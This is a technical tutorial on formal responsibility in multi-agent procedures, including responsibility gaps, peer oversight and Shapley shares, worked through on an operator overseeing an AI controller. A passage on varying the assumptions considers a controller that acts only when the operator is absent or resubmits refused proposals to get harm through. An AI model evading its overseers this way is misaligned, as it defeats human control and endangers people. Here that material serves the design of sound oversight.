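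2. Events can continue from there so that Ana can always force "no" and never "yes". She makes a move that guarantees "no". If every possible result of that move also let her force "yes", she could have forced "yes" already, so at least one result doesn't. Repeating this leads to an end point marked "no".
3. Nobody else could force "yes" on this continuation, because two agents can't have the power to force opposite outcomes.
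4. Since the procedure is gap-free, somebody is responsible for this "no". That person must have been able to force "yes" before the earliest point at which anyone could force anything, which is impossible.

### Where the theorem stops

The result fails once there is a third possible outcome. Suppose a company has three suppliers. The operator rules out one, and the controller then orders from one of the other two. The operator could have ruled out whichever supplier gets the order and is therefore responsible, so the procedure is gap-free. But nobody can choose freely among all three. Naumov and Tao give a similar counterexample, in which one agent can prevent any single outcome. A modeller who adds "postpone" to "approve" and "refuse" should therefore count responsible agents instead of looking for dictators.

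With imperfect information there are only bounds. Using their definition of epistemic ability, Naumov and Tao proved two things:

- If every path has a point where one agent can *knowingly* force either outcome, the procedure is gap-free.
- If the procedure is gap-free, every path has a point where one agent can knowingly force one outcome and could also force the other, though perhaps without knowing how.

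Neither statement holds in reverse. For the second, the counterexample is the two production lines when the operator has the extra button that stops both. The operator can then knowingly ensure safety, and some other button would lead to harm, though the operator can't tell which. Every path therefore meets the second condition. Yet if the operator guesses correctly and stops only the dangerous line, nobody is responsible for the safe ending, because the operator could not knowingly have caused harm.

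Few people would worry about that gap. The gap in the original two-button version is worse because it includes the injuries that follow a wrong guess.

### Avoiding diffusion has the same price

Naumov and Tao consider procedures in which agents take turns and see every earlier move. They prove that any such procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, however many outcomes it has. The proof reduces the procedure to its smallest equivalent tree, but a small example shows the main idea. Suppose Ana can reject a request or pass it to Ben, who accepts or rejects it. If Ben accepts, both are responsible, because either could have rejected it. To avoid this diffusion, no agent can have a choice between deciding the outcome and passing the decision on.

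A dictator is always responsible for the result, so a diffusion-free procedure of this kind has exactly one responsible agent at every end point. However, a procedure with a dictator can still have diffusion. Under the US Constitution, Congress can force either result from the start, but it shares responsibility with the President when a vetoed bill fails.

The procedure in which the dispatcher passes a case to either Ana or Ben is diffusion-free, because only the person who receives the case is responsible for the result.

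With only two agents, even that much sharing is impossible. The procedure can be treated as a game won by the first agent to become the dictator. Because the game has two players and no draws, one of them has a winning strategy, and so can force any outcome from the start. That agent is responsible at every end point, so the other is responsible at none. If an approval right gives both the controller and the operator real power over the result, there must be an outcome for which both are responsible.

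The agents have to take turns. When three people vote by secret ballot, there is no diffusion and no dictator, but only because none of them is ever responsible for anything.

### The running case has both faults

| End point | Outcome | Responsible for it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | the action happens | controller, operator | diffusion |
| REFUSED | no action | operator | one agent |
| HELD | no action | nobody | gap |

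The operator is a dictator at REVIEW, so every path through that point ends with somebody responsible, but the path to HELD bypasses it. At START, either agent can prevent the action but neither can force it, so the theorem predicts the responsibility gap. The diffusion of responsibility arises because the controller can choose at START either to settle the outcome by holding the action or to pass the decision to the operator.

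Both kinds of outcome disappear in an invented variant where the operator can order the action even if the controller holds, and everything else stays the same. The operator can now force either outcome from the start and is responsible for every outcome. The controller is never responsible, even when it proposes a harmful action, because holding would not have guaranteed safety if the operator could still order the action.

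This redesign gives every outcome one responsible agent, but the controller may still be proposing exactly the same harmful actions. A company could use such a redesign to move all the responsibility onto its operator by adding a button that the operator never presses.

### Responsibility for the lack of a responsible agent

Another response to a responsibility gap is to ask who could have prevented the gap. An agent is *second-order responsible* for an outcome if the outcome happened, nobody was counterfactually responsible for it, and the agent had a strategy to rule out that combination. The strategy may allow the outcome, as long as somebody would then be counterfactually responsible for it.

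Jiang and Naumov explain this with two factories that each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, of which 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides first and factory B sees its choice. If A dumps its waste, the fish die whatever B does. Nobody is counterfactually responsible, because A could not have stopped B from killing them. But if A had held back, B could have saved the fish, and would have been responsible if it had killed them. A is therefore second-order responsible.

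If nobody could have prevented the gap either, the modeller can go on to third-order responsibility, and so on. In Jiang and Naumov's example, a reviewer who fails to review a conference paper is responsible for the missing review. If the paper had no reviewer, the programme chair is second-order responsible. If the chair fell ill and nobody took over, there is a second-order gap.

When agents take turns with perfect information and the outcome was avoidable, this search always ends. Shi proved that a game with N end points has no gap left at order N − 1. Jiang and Naumov lowered this to order n for games in which n agents each act once. With five agents who each choose between two moves, the limit falls from 31 to 5.

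In the running case, the controller is second-order responsible at HELD because it could have proposed the action, which would have ensured that either the action happened or the operator was responsible for refusing it. A controller that never proposes an urgently needed dose is therefore still responsible in this second-order sense.

The missile procedure is different because the officers act at the same moment. An agent could avoid the responsibility gap only by guaranteeing a launch, which none of the three can do, so the gap remains at every order of responsibility. If the second officer saw whether the first had turned the key, there would be no gap. The second officer would be responsible for refusing after the first had turned the key, the first would be second-order responsible for refusing, and the President would be third-order responsible for withholding the launch order.

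#### What this implies for the designer

Shi points out that managers who assign tasks, and bodies that set rules, are often responsible for the lack of a responsible person. Shi gives an example from the Montana clemency case, in which legislators introduced a bill in December 2014 to let the Governor grant clemency whatever the Board decided. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the Board had then denied the petition, nobody would have been responsible for the prisoner's staying in jail, either counterfactually or under Shi's test for seeing to it. The legislature would have been responsible for that gap, since passing the bill would have let the Governor decide.

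The example needs three agents. Shi proved that in a two-agent game, those two tests together always find someone responsible for an avoidable outcome.

To apply this to an approval system, the modeller adds a point before START where the designer chooses the procedure. Suppose the choice is between the running case and the variant in which the operator can order the action. If the designer picks the running case and the controller holds, the designer is second-order responsible for the missed action, because the other procedure would have had no gap. This verdict depends on the tree including that alternative, and a designer left out of the model can't be responsible for anything.

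Jiang and Naumov recommend higher-order responsibility partly because it can identify an individual where the usual approach assigns responsibility to a group, but it doesn't always do so. In the Montana example, the Board is also responsible for the gap, since it could have recommended clemency and left the Governor to decide. In the approval system, the designer shares second-order responsibility with the controller. But only the designer is a person, so a company that wants somebody to answer for missed actions should start with the designer.

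### Peer oversight

Mohsen and Naumov take the opposite attitude to shared responsibility. They define *peer k-oversight* as the requirement that at least k agents are counterfactually responsible on every path from a starting point to a harmful ending. Nobody has to be responsible for a harmless ending. One-oversight rules out responsibility gaps for harm. The running case has two-oversight, because both agents are responsible at HARM.

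Their main example has six factories and three lakes. The factories discharge waste in turn. Each factory chooses between two lakes, and four factories can reach each lake. The fish in a lake die only if all four discharge there. If a single AI agent makes every decision, it alone is responsible when fish die. If one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either agent can put one discharge into each lake. The other can add at most two to any lake, so no lake gets more than three of the four discharges needed to kill its fish. Each agent can save the fish without help, so both are responsible if the fish die.

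Two-oversight protects against a single faulty or malicious agent, since another agent on the path could still have prevented the harm. More generally, oversight by k + 1 agents protects against k colluding agents. This resembles *separation of duty* in information security, which requires different people to carry out the crucial steps of a process.

#### The irrecoverability index

How much oversight a procedure can have depends on the shape of its tree. Mohsen and Naumov measure this with an *irrecoverability index*, which a modeller calculates backwards from the harm:

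1. Give index 0 to every harmful ending, and to every point from which harm is inevitable.
2. Give index 1 to every remaining point with at least one branch to a point of index 0. Then add any point whose branches all lead to points that already have an index, and repeat until there are no more to add.
3. Do the same for index 2, using branches to points of index 1, and continue upwards.
4. Give index ∞ to any point that never receives a number.

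For the running case, the result is:

| Point | Index | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HARM | 0 | the harm has happened |
| REVIEW | 1 | one branch leads to HARM |
| START | 2 | one branch leads to REVIEW |
| HELD, REFUSED | ∞ | no branch leads to harm |

The index at the root is 2. Informally, two separate mistakes stand between the start and the harm.

Mohsen and Naumov proved that some division of the decisions achieves k-oversight exactly when every starting point has an index of at least k. In that case k agents are enough. The construction numbers the agents 1 to k and gives each agent all the points whose index equals its number.

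It works because a single step can lower the index by at most one, and every decision point has at least one branch that doesn't lower it. Each agent's safe strategy is to take such a branch. To fall from k or more to 0, the index has to pass through k, k − 1 and so on down to 1, and at each of these values the agent in charge must have chosen a branch that lowered it. Any of the k agents could therefore have prevented the harm alone.

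In the running case, the construction assigns REVIEW to one agent and START to another, as the operator and the controller already divide them. Reallocating these decision points cannot make three agents responsible. That would require another decision point, such as a second review that must also end in approval.

The whole calculation takes time polynomial in the size of the model, and it also works for processes that loop.

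### Points that nobody can control

The construction can assign decisions that no person or program can make. Mohsen and Naumov compare procedures that have the same points, branches, starting points and harmful endings, and they place no restriction on who controls what. Their model allows some points to belong to nature instead of an agent, but the construction can reassign those points to agents.

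The veto right with unreliable messages shows the problem. AWAY has index 0 because a lost message makes harm inevitable. DELIVERY and REVIEW have index 1 and START has index 2, so the algorithm reports that two-oversight is possible. But the agent who gets REVIEW also gets DELIVERY, so that agent would have to decide whether messages arrive. In reality, if the message is lost and harm follows, only the controller is responsible.

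A small correction deals with chance. At a chance point, use the lowest index among its branches, without adding one. This rule is not in Mohsen and Naumov's article, but their proof carries over, because an agent who can avoid harm from a chance point can avoid it whichever branch chance takes. Here are the results, with ∞ for a point that can't lead to harm:

| Point | Veto right, published index | Veto right, corrected | Approval right, corrected |
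|---|---|---|---|
| START | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| DELIVERY | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| REVIEW | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AWAY | 0 | 0 | ∞ |

When messages can fail, the veto right therefore supports only one-oversight, while the approval right still supports two.

Other points belong to a particular agent for practical reasons. In the abort tree where the controller can ignore a stop command, START has index 2, while RUNNING and COMMAND have index 1, so the construction gives the latter two to the same agent. If that agent is the operator, the operator has to control whether the controller obeys, which is realistic only if a mechanism enforces the stop.

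If the published index at the start is below k, no allocation achieves k-oversight, because even control over chance would not be enough. If it is k or higher, the engineers still have to check that each agent can control the points in their list. The method assumes that agents act one at a time and see everything that has happened, so an operator who can't read the proposals may not provide the oversight that the index indicates.

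### Defect or protection?

Pavel Naumov co-wrote both the paper that treats diffusion of responsibility as generally undesirable and the paper that uses it as a safeguard.

Diffusion is criticised for inviting a "circle of blame", in which everyone blames somebody else, and a bystander effect, in which everyone waits for somebody else to act. Naumov discusses the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving vehicle. In a simplified model of that case, the autopilot hands control to the human driver, who then fails to avoid the collision. Both are counterfactually responsible, the autopilot because it could have kept control and driven safely. Naumov proposes that the human alone should decide when to take over. The autopilot could then no longer guarantee safety, and only the human would be responsible for a crash after taking over.

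That may be a better design, since drivers would no longer receive control without asking for it. But the benefit would come from the better handover. Having fewer responsible agents doesn't make anyone safer, and can mean that fewer agents are able to prevent the harm.

In another of Naumov's examples, three self-driving cars approach a junction, and each either slows down or keeps its speed. They collide only if all three do the same. If they choose in turn and see the earlier choices, the second and third cars can each prevent a collision, so both are responsible if one happens. Naumov notes that hiding the first car's choice from the second removes this diffusion of responsibility. It does so because the second car can no longer tell which move is safe. An engineer who hid the choice to make blame easier to assign would therefore also remove a safeguard.

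It is a mistake to close a responsibility gap by blaming everyone. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026), a paper about agents that restrict one another's movements, warns that holding all of them responsible without further analysis leads to "responsibility gluts", in which too many agents are blamed. That objection doesn't apply to peer oversight, because each agent it counts as responsible could have prevented the harm alone.

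If two agents can each stop an action from the start, nobody can force it from the start, and the argument for Naumov and Tao's gap theorem shows that the action can fail to happen without anyone being responsible. This holds for every yes/no procedure with perfect information, and it explains why the missile procedure and the running case have both faults. A company that lets two people block a dangerous action must accept that a useful one may not happen and that nobody will be counterfactually responsible for its absence. That is clearly acceptable for a missile launch but may not be for urgent medicine.

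The bystander effect is a more serious objection, because it concerns whether people use the powers they have. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), subtitled "Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, if Everyone Turns a Blind Eye", describes two experiments in which participants cross-checked an automated system alone or with a partner. The experiments tested whether *social loafing*, the tendency to put in less effort when working in a group, cancels the advantage of a second monitor.

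Adding a second reviewer can make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on how careful each reviewer remains, as some invented figures show. Suppose that reviewers make mistakes independently and that one working alone misses 10% of harmful proposals. If two reviewers are each just as careful, both miss only 1%. If each relies on the other and misses 30%, both miss 9%, which is hardly better than one reviewer working alone. If each misses 40%, both miss 16%, which is worse than having one reviewer. In all three cases, the number of reviewers who could have stopped the harm is two.

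## Compare candidate allocations before deployment: a worked procedure

Counting the people who could have stopped a harm is not enough to choose between two designs, since adding a second careless reviewer raises the count and can still make the system more dangerous. A company also needs to know how often each design would let harm through and how many useful actions it would block. The following procedure is a construction that combines the methods described so far:

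1. List the harms, including the harm done when a useful action doesn't happen.
2. Build one model for each candidate allocation of authority.
3. Keep everything except the authority the same in all the models.
4. On every path that ends in harm, work out who could have prevented it.
5. Add probabilities and costs.
6. Change the assumptions one at a time and see whether the ranking changes.

### Three rights in the same five situations

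Suppose a company is choosing between an approval right, a veto right and an abort right over the same controller. It counts two bad endings: HARM, when a harmful action goes ahead, and LOST, when a useful one doesn't. The numbers here are invented, and a real comparison would need measured ones. The assumptions are:

- The operator is available with probability 0.9.
- An available operator recognises a harmful action with probability 0.8. A harmful action that the operator doesn't recognise looks exactly like a safe one.
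- Under the abort right, the warning leaves enough time to stop the action with probability 0.6, and the screen shows whether there is still time.
- These three things are independent of each other.
- The operator always stops an action they recognise as dangerous and never stops any other.
- Nobody can override a refusal, and a stop that comes in time prevents all the harm.

For a harmful action, there are five possible situations. They are the same under all three rights, and only the results differ:

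| Situation | Probability | Approval | Veto | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator absent | 0.100 | stopped | harm | harm |
| Recognises danger, in time | 0.432 | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Recognises danger, too late to abort | 0.288 | stopped | stopped | harm |
| Misses danger, in time | 0.108 | harm* | harm* | harm* |
| Misses danger, too late to abort | 0.072 | harm* | harm* | harm |

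An asterisk marks the harms that the operator could have prevented by stopping everything. Adding up the rows gives the main results:

| | Approval | Veto | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that cause harm | 18% | 28% | 56.8% |
| Share of those harms the operator could have stopped by blanket refusal | 100% | about 64% | about 19% |
| Share the operator could have stopped while letting useful actions through | none | none | none |

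The approval right produces the fewest harms, but the operator could have prevented every one of them. The abort right produces about three times as many harms, and the operator could have prevented only a fifth of them. A company that chose the design with the fewest "responsible" operators would therefore choose the abort right, the most dangerous of the three. The controller is counterfactually responsible for all the harms under every right, because it could have held.

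The last row is zero because these operators always act on danger they recognise. Every harm they could still have stopped looked to them like a safe action, so they could have stopped it only by stopping safe actions too.

The 19% for aborts also depends on the screen that shows whether there is still time to stop the action. Without it, an operator who misses the danger can't tell an action that can still be stopped from one that can't. No single move prevents harm in both cases, so the figure would fall to zero under the definition by Baier and colleagues.

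### Changing only the authority

Models built separately tend to become inconsistent. If one engineer models the approval system and another the veto system, the second may leave out lost messages or give the controller an extra move. Differences in the results may then come from the modelling rather than from the choice between approval and veto.

The modeller can avoid this by using the logic that Galimullin and colleagues developed for granting and revoking actions. Its transition function covers every combination of actions, including actions that an agent doesn't currently have. The modeller can therefore describe the system once and represent each allocation as a different list of available actions.

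This works directly for an abort right, which the modeller grants or removes, but not for the difference between approval and veto. These differ in what happens when the operator is silent, which the transition function determines. The modeller can add an artificial agent, the "gate", with two actions that take effect when the operator is silent: "block" and "release". Revoking "release" leaves an approval right, and revoking "block" leaves a veto right. The gate always keeps one action, as the logic requires, and everything else stays the same.

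Changing an operator's authority can also change what the operator observes. An operator with an approval right reads a description of an action, while an operator with an abort right watches the action's effects, which may be easier to recognise as dangerous. If operators recognise 50% of harmful proposals but 90% of harmful actions in progress, harm follows in 55% of cases under the veto right and 51.4% under the abort right. The modeller should enter this difference in recognition rates as a separate assumption, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on it.

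### Include the useful actions

Under the approval right, 10% of safe actions are lost because the operator is absent. Under the veto and abort rights, none are lost, since the operators never stop a safe action. Nobody is counterfactually responsible for the lost actions, because the absent operator couldn't respond and the controller couldn't act without approval.

To compare 10% of the safe proposals with 18% of the harmful ones, the company needs to know how common each kind is and what each mistake costs. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposals are harmful and that losing a useful action costs €500:

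| Per 1,000 proposals | Approval | Veto | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harms | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Expected useful actions lost | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost if each harm costs €100,000 | €229,500 | €280,000 | €568,000 |
| Expected cost if each harm costs €10,000 | €67,500 | €28,000 | €56,800 |

The approval right is the cheapest if a harm costs €100,000 and the most expensive if it costs €10,000. The approval and veto rights cost the same when a harm costs €49,500. Provided the operator is sometimes absent, this figure does not depend on how often they are available or how good they are at recognising danger. The two rights differ only when the operator is absent, so choosing between them means deciding what should happen to a proposal that nobody has looked at. The approval right is better when the proportion of harmful proposals exceeds B/(B + H), where H is the cost of a harm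 and B is the benefit of a useful action, as before. This is the same threshold as for an operator who can't read the proposal.

An expected cost may not show who bears it. If the harm is an injury to a customer and the loss is the company's own revenue, the company may reasonably set a limit on the number of injuries first, then compare expected costs only among the designs that meet it.

### Vary the assumptions

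Write a for the probability that the operator is available, r for recognition and t for being in time. The probability of harm from a harmful action is then a(1 − r) under approval, 1 − ar under veto and 1 − art under abort. Changing one number at a time gives:

| | Approval | Veto | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 18% | 28% | 56.8% |
| Available 50% of the time | 10% | 60% | 76% |
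| Recognises 95% of harmful actions | 4.5% | 14.5% | 48.7% |
| In time for 95% of aborts | 18% | 28% | 31.6% |

In the second row, the approval system does less harm because its operator is away more often, but it also loses half of the useful actions. An operator who was always away would block every harmful action and every useful one, which is why the first step of the procedure includes harmful inaction.

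Independence is also an assumption. For example, subtle dangers may take longer to notice, so the cases an operator recognises may often be the ones where it is too late to abort. With recognition at 80% and timing at 60%, an available operator could recognise the danger and act in time in 40% to 60% of cases. The figure for the abort right could therefore be from 46% to 64%.

The results change much more if the controller can choose when to act. If it can tell when the operator is absent, it can act only then, and harm follows every time under the veto and abort rights. Under the approval right, this gains it nothing because it needs an answer from the operator. It does best by acting when the operator is available, and it then succeeds 20% of the time.

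The controller may also be able to resubmit a refused proposal. If it can make a harmful proposal five times, and the operator's availability and attention are independent each time, the probability that at least one gets through under the approval right is 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63%. This figure is pessimistic because an operator who has spotted the danger once will probably spot it again, but the company should still find out whether refused proposals can be resubmitted.

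The modeller should also vary the order of moves. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, three dancers each pick a costume, and their team is disqualified unless Ann, the only woman, wears the same colour as Bob or Charles. If all three choose at once and neither man matches Ann, nobody is counterfactually responsible. If Ann chooses first, both men are responsible, since either could have matched her. If she chooses last, only she is responsible. But if two agents could each have prevented a harm when everyone chose at once, each could still have prevented it in any order, so a company can't remove that kind of shared responsibility by rearranging turns.

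### Dividing responsibility into shares

So far, each agent has received a yes or a no. Some companies and courts will also want a number, for example to divide a penalty. The usual method is the *Shapley value*, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings among its members.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues apply it as follows. They first list the smallest groups that could have prevented the outcome at some point on the actual path. A group has the value 1 if it contains one of these smallest groups, and 0 otherwise. With n agents, the share of agent a is

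Σ |Γ|! (n − |Γ| − 1)! / n! × (value of Γ with a − value of Γ)

where the sum covers every group Γ that doesn't include a. An easier way to think of this is to imagine the agents entering an empty room in a random order. At some moment the people in the room become able to prevent the outcome, and the agent who has just come in gets the credit. An agent's share is the proportion of all possible orders in which this happens on their arrival.

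In the story of the poisoned king, suppose that all four leaders drop their pills into the cup: N and E their poison (1 and 3 grams), W and S their antidote (3 and 5). The 4 grams of antidote left over kill him. No leader could have saved the king alone. The smallest groups that could are:

- N and S, by both holding back;
- E and S, by both holding back;
- W and S, if W adds the antidote and S holds back;
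- N, E and W, if E adds the poison and the other two hold back.

There are 24 possible orders of arrival. S makes the difference when arriving second or third, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders, so S's share is 6/12. The other three are interchangeable in the list of groups, so they divide the rest equally, at 2/12 each. Yazdanpanah and colleagues comment that "with more power comes more responsibility", but power here does not depend on how much poison someone carries, so E gets the same share as N despite having three times as much.

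### Shares for approvers

The same method gives shares for some common approval designs. Suppose a harmful action went ahead and everyone involved was at their screen.

With a controller and one approver, either agent could have prevented the harm alone. If the agents join a coalition one at a time in random order, the first to join makes the coalition able to prevent the harm. Each agent is equally likely to be first, so each gets a responsibility share of 1/2. With two approvers who must both say yes, any of the three agents could have prevented the harm alone, so each gets 1/3.

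The third design has two approvers who answer simultaneously, and one yes is enough. The smallest groups that could have prevented the harm are the controller alone and the two approvers together. Of the six orders in which the three can join a group, the controller makes the difference in the four where it joins first or second. Each approver makes the difference in only one, where the other approver joins first and it joins second. The controller therefore gets 2/3 and each approver 1/6.

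Using the earlier figures for availability and recognition, and assuming that the two approvers' absences and mistakes are independent, the designs compare like this:

| Design | Controller's share | Each approver's share | Harmful proposals that cause harm | Useful proposals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1/2 | 1/2 | 18% | 10% |
| Two approvers, both must say yes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3.2% | 19% |
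| Two approvers, one yes is enough | 2/3 | 1/6 | 32.8% | 1% |

Adding a second approver reduces the first one's share of responsibility, whether both must approve or one approval is enough. The probability of harm falls by more than four-fifths if both must approve, but nearly doubles if one approval is enough. A smaller share therefore does not show that a design is safer. Shares divide the responsibility for a harm that has already happened, and they add up to 1 however likely the harm was.

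They also measure power rather than conduct. Suppose one approval is enough, Ana approves and Ben refuses. Both still get 1/6, because the list of groups depends only on what each could have done. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest using shares to divide a legal sanction. Ana and Ben would then each pay €10,000 of a €60,000 penalty, although Ben did what he should have. The remaining €40,000 would fall on a machine, so in practice on its owner. If Ben had answered second, after seeing Ana refuse, and had approved, he and the controller would get 1/2 each and Ana nothing. This seems fairer, but it depends on the order in which the system collects the answers.

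### When harm is a matter of probability

The operator in the comparison had some influence over the chance of harm even where nothing could rule harm out. Several recent models assign responsibility for this kind of influence.

Mu and Najib replace the values 0 and 1 in the Shapley formula with probabilities. A group's value is the probability of the outcome if its members do what they actually did and everyone else does their best to avoid it. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction on a snowy road and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. Each car might have failed to stop even if it had braked, with probability 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

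| Cars that keep to what they did | Chance of a crash if the rest brake |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| first only | 0.6 |
| second only | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.12 |

The first car's degree of responsibility is 0.64, the average of what it adds to an empty group (0.6 − 0.12) and what it adds to the second car (1 − 0.2). The second car's is 0.24. These sum to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the *attributable value*. It is the chance of a crash given what the cars did, minus the lowest chance they could have achieved. The remaining 0.12 is due to the snow.

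If the controller has proposed or started a harmful action, the operator can reduce the chance of harm from 18% to 0 under the approval right, from 28% to 10% under the veto right, and from 56.8% to 46% under the abort right. By the same subtraction, the operator controls 18 percentage points of the risk under both approval and veto, so the extra 10 points under veto come entirely from the default. Under abort, the operator controls only 10.8 points, and even a better operator can't reduce the other 46.

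In the snow example, the first car has the larger share because its brakes are more reliable. This makes sense as a measure of influence, but it gives a company an awkward incentive to fit a slower stop button, which would reduce its operators' measured responsibility.

Gladyshev, Alechina and their co-authors go further and drop the requirement that the harm has happened. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, point to offences such as reckless driving or leaving a gun where a child can reach it. They express three tests in their logic, each of which also requires that the agent knew of a better option:

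- *Threshold.* The agent let the risk go above a fixed limit and could have kept it within that limit.
- *Not the safest.* The agent could have made the risk lower than it was.
- *Increase.* The agent raised the risk above its earlier level and could have avoided doing so.

In one of their examples, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment, and the three available treatments reduce this to 55%, 30% or 10%. An adviser who picks either of the first two fails the second test but passes the third, because every treatment is better than none. In another example, a self-driving car on a motorway has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed, 0.005% if it speeds up and none if it stops in a car park. Only speeding up counts as an increase, but keeping the same speed also fails the "not the safest" test.

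These tests can also apply to the company that chooses the allocation. Suppose it now uses the veto right and is considering the other two. If it switches to the abort right, it increases the chance that a harmful action causes harm from 28% to 56.8%, and it is responsible for that increase even if no accident follows. If it keeps the veto right, it fails only the "not the safest" test, since the approval right was available. But if the company could also switch the controller off, the approval right fails that test too, for the same reason as the car that doesn't stop in a car park. The increase test is usually more sensible for a system that already does useful work, although a company can pass it while keeping a dangerous system, as long as it doesn't make the system more dangerous.

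The papers also differ in how they treat the other agents. A 2025 model by Mu, Najib and Oren keeps everyone else's behaviour fixed, as the causal test does. Gladyshev and colleagues instead require that an agent could have reduced the risk whatever the others did. For an operator and a controller that may react to being watched, their requirement is safer.

#### Why the harms need separate scores

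An agent's shares of responsibility for separate harms can't simply be added together to get its share for the combined outcome. Yazdanpanah and colleagues state that an agent's share for "murder or robbery" equals the sum of its shares for the two crimes, provided that some group is responsible for each. But across all agents, the shares for the murder add up to 1 and so do those for the robbery, so the shares for the combined outcome would add up to 2, when they can't add up to more than 1.

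A simple case also refutes Mu and Najib's claim that degrees of responsibility add up if the two outcomes never occur together and aren't jointly certain. Suppose approving leads to harm half the time, while refusing loses something useful half the time. An operator who approves has a degree of 0.5 for the harm and 0 for the loss. For "harm or loss" the degree is 0 rather than 0.5, because refusing would have been just as likely to end badly. A company should therefore report HARM, LOST and "HARM or LOST" separately.

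Mu and Najib also use their measure to predict behaviour. They subtract a penalty for responsibility from each agent's reward, then look for strategies that no agent would want to change alone. This would help when a controller learns from rewards. But their worked example isn't a safe template, because its formula gives a crash zero probability when neither car brakes.

### How hard the calculations are

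Whether a computer can do all this depends heavily on how the modeller writes the system down. An *explicit* model lists every point or state, while a *compact* model describes the states by variables and rules. A compact model with 30 yes/no settings may fit on a page, but it can have 2³⁰ states, more than a billion. An algorithm that is fast on an explicit model may be impractical on a compact one, because it would have to list all the states first.

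He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, compare the two kinds of input for ATL and related logics. The main results for responsibility are:

| Question | Input | Worst-case cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an agent counterfactually responsible, if everyone sees everything? | explicit tree | linear in the size of the tree, for a fixed formula | Shi |
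| Can a group guarantee an outcome, if everyone sees everything? | explicit list of states | polynomial | He and colleagues |
| The same | compact | EXP-complete | He and colleagues |
| Is a group responsible, using uniform strategies? | explicit list of states and the path | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Yazdanpanah and colleagues |
| Can a group guarantee an outcome, using uniform strategies? | compact | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete | He and colleagues |
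| Is a procedure free of diffusion? | Boolean formula | Π₂-complete | Jiang and Naumov |
| Is it free of gaps? | Boolean formula | Π₃-complete | Jiang and Naumov |
| What is an agent's degree of responsibility? | explicit list with probabilities | within PSPACE | Mu and Najib |
| Is an agent responsible for a risk? | explicit tree with probabilities | polynomial | Gladyshev and colleagues |

"Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class. EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and PSPACE those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly given a solution. A computer that could get instant answers to NP questions could solve any Δ₂ᴾ problem quickly. Pᴺᴱˣᴾ is similar, but the solutions to the questions may be exponentially long.

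Uniform strategies require more computation because working backwards no longer works. A move that looks good at one point also commits the operator to that move at every point that looks the same to them, so the computer may have to test whole strategies. With 20 information sets and two moves at each, there are more than a million strategies.

He and colleagues also show that the definition of ability affects the problem's complexity. When the operator has a single move and the input is compact, the problem is in PSPACE if the move only has to work in the actual state, as Yazdanpanah and colleagues require. It is Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete if the move has to work in every state the operator considers possible, as Baier and colleagues require. The definition that is fairer to operators is therefore harder to check, unless some complexity classes that researchers believe to be different turn out to be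 the same.

The results for diffusion and gaps concern procedures in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order and knowing all the earlier moves. Jiang and Naumov count only the responsibility for breaking a rule, such as "no fish may die". An agent passes the ability test if there is a move that works for all later moves, which gives the pattern "there is, for all" (∃∀). A procedure has no gap if, in every harmful case, some agent had this ability. Checking this has the pattern "for all, there is, for all" and belongs to the class Π₃. A procedure has no diffusion if no two agents both had this ability. An agent lacks the ability if for every move there is a later move that spoils it, so this check has only the pattern "for all, there is" and belongs to Π₂.

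Jiang and Naumov proved that checking for both faults together is only Π₂-complete. Perhaps surprisingly, checking that every harmful case has exactly one responsible agent is therefore easier in theory than checking that it has at least one.

### What current tools can handle

The comparison of the three rights fits in a spreadsheet, which is enough for most single approval steps. When many agents interact or the controller can act repeatedly, a *model checker* becomes useful. This is software that determines whether a formula is true in a given model. Galimullin and colleagues list three that handle ATL and its extension with knowledge: MCMAS, STV and VITAMIN. Engineers have used such logics to check electronic voting protocols, autonomous submarines and smart contracts.

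*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) applies MCMAS to teams of people and drones that search a disaster area. Its largest model has two teams and 11 agents. The properties it checks include safety and control, such as when a drone's choice might conflict with a person's authority. When a property fails, MCMAS produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps leading to the failure, which the engineer can use to explain why the model forbids an action. A counterexample also helps compare allocations, since it shows a path on which the operator never had the power to intervene.

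The number of agents is a poor guide to how hard a model is to check, especially when the agents can't see everything. Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Knapik (2019), in *STV*, tested tools on the last tricks of a bridge game. MCMAS took about 70,000 times as long on the second-smallest version as on the smallest, and it timed out on the third. STV's search handled three more sizes by discarding any partial strategy if another covered the same situations and left fewer possible results. Kurpiewski and colleagues still concluded that no tool at the time could handle even toy examples satisfactorily.

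STV also uses a shortcut that a modeller can follow by hand. It first checks whether the group could succeed with full information. If not, the group can't succeed with less, and no further search is needed. Passing a second, stricter test establishes that a suitable strategy exists. Only cases that pass the first test but fail the second need a full search. An operator can therefore check the ordinary win set first and look for a uniform strategy only if the harm was preventable with full information.

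Calculating shares of responsibility takes further computation. Yazdanpanah and colleagues show that checking one group on a path with k earlier states takes at most 1 + k(1 + g) runs of a model checker, where g is the size of the group. For one operator and ten earlier states, that is at most 21 runs. But the Shapley formula covers every possible group, and 20 agents can form over a million groups, so a modeller should merge agents who always act together before calculating shares.

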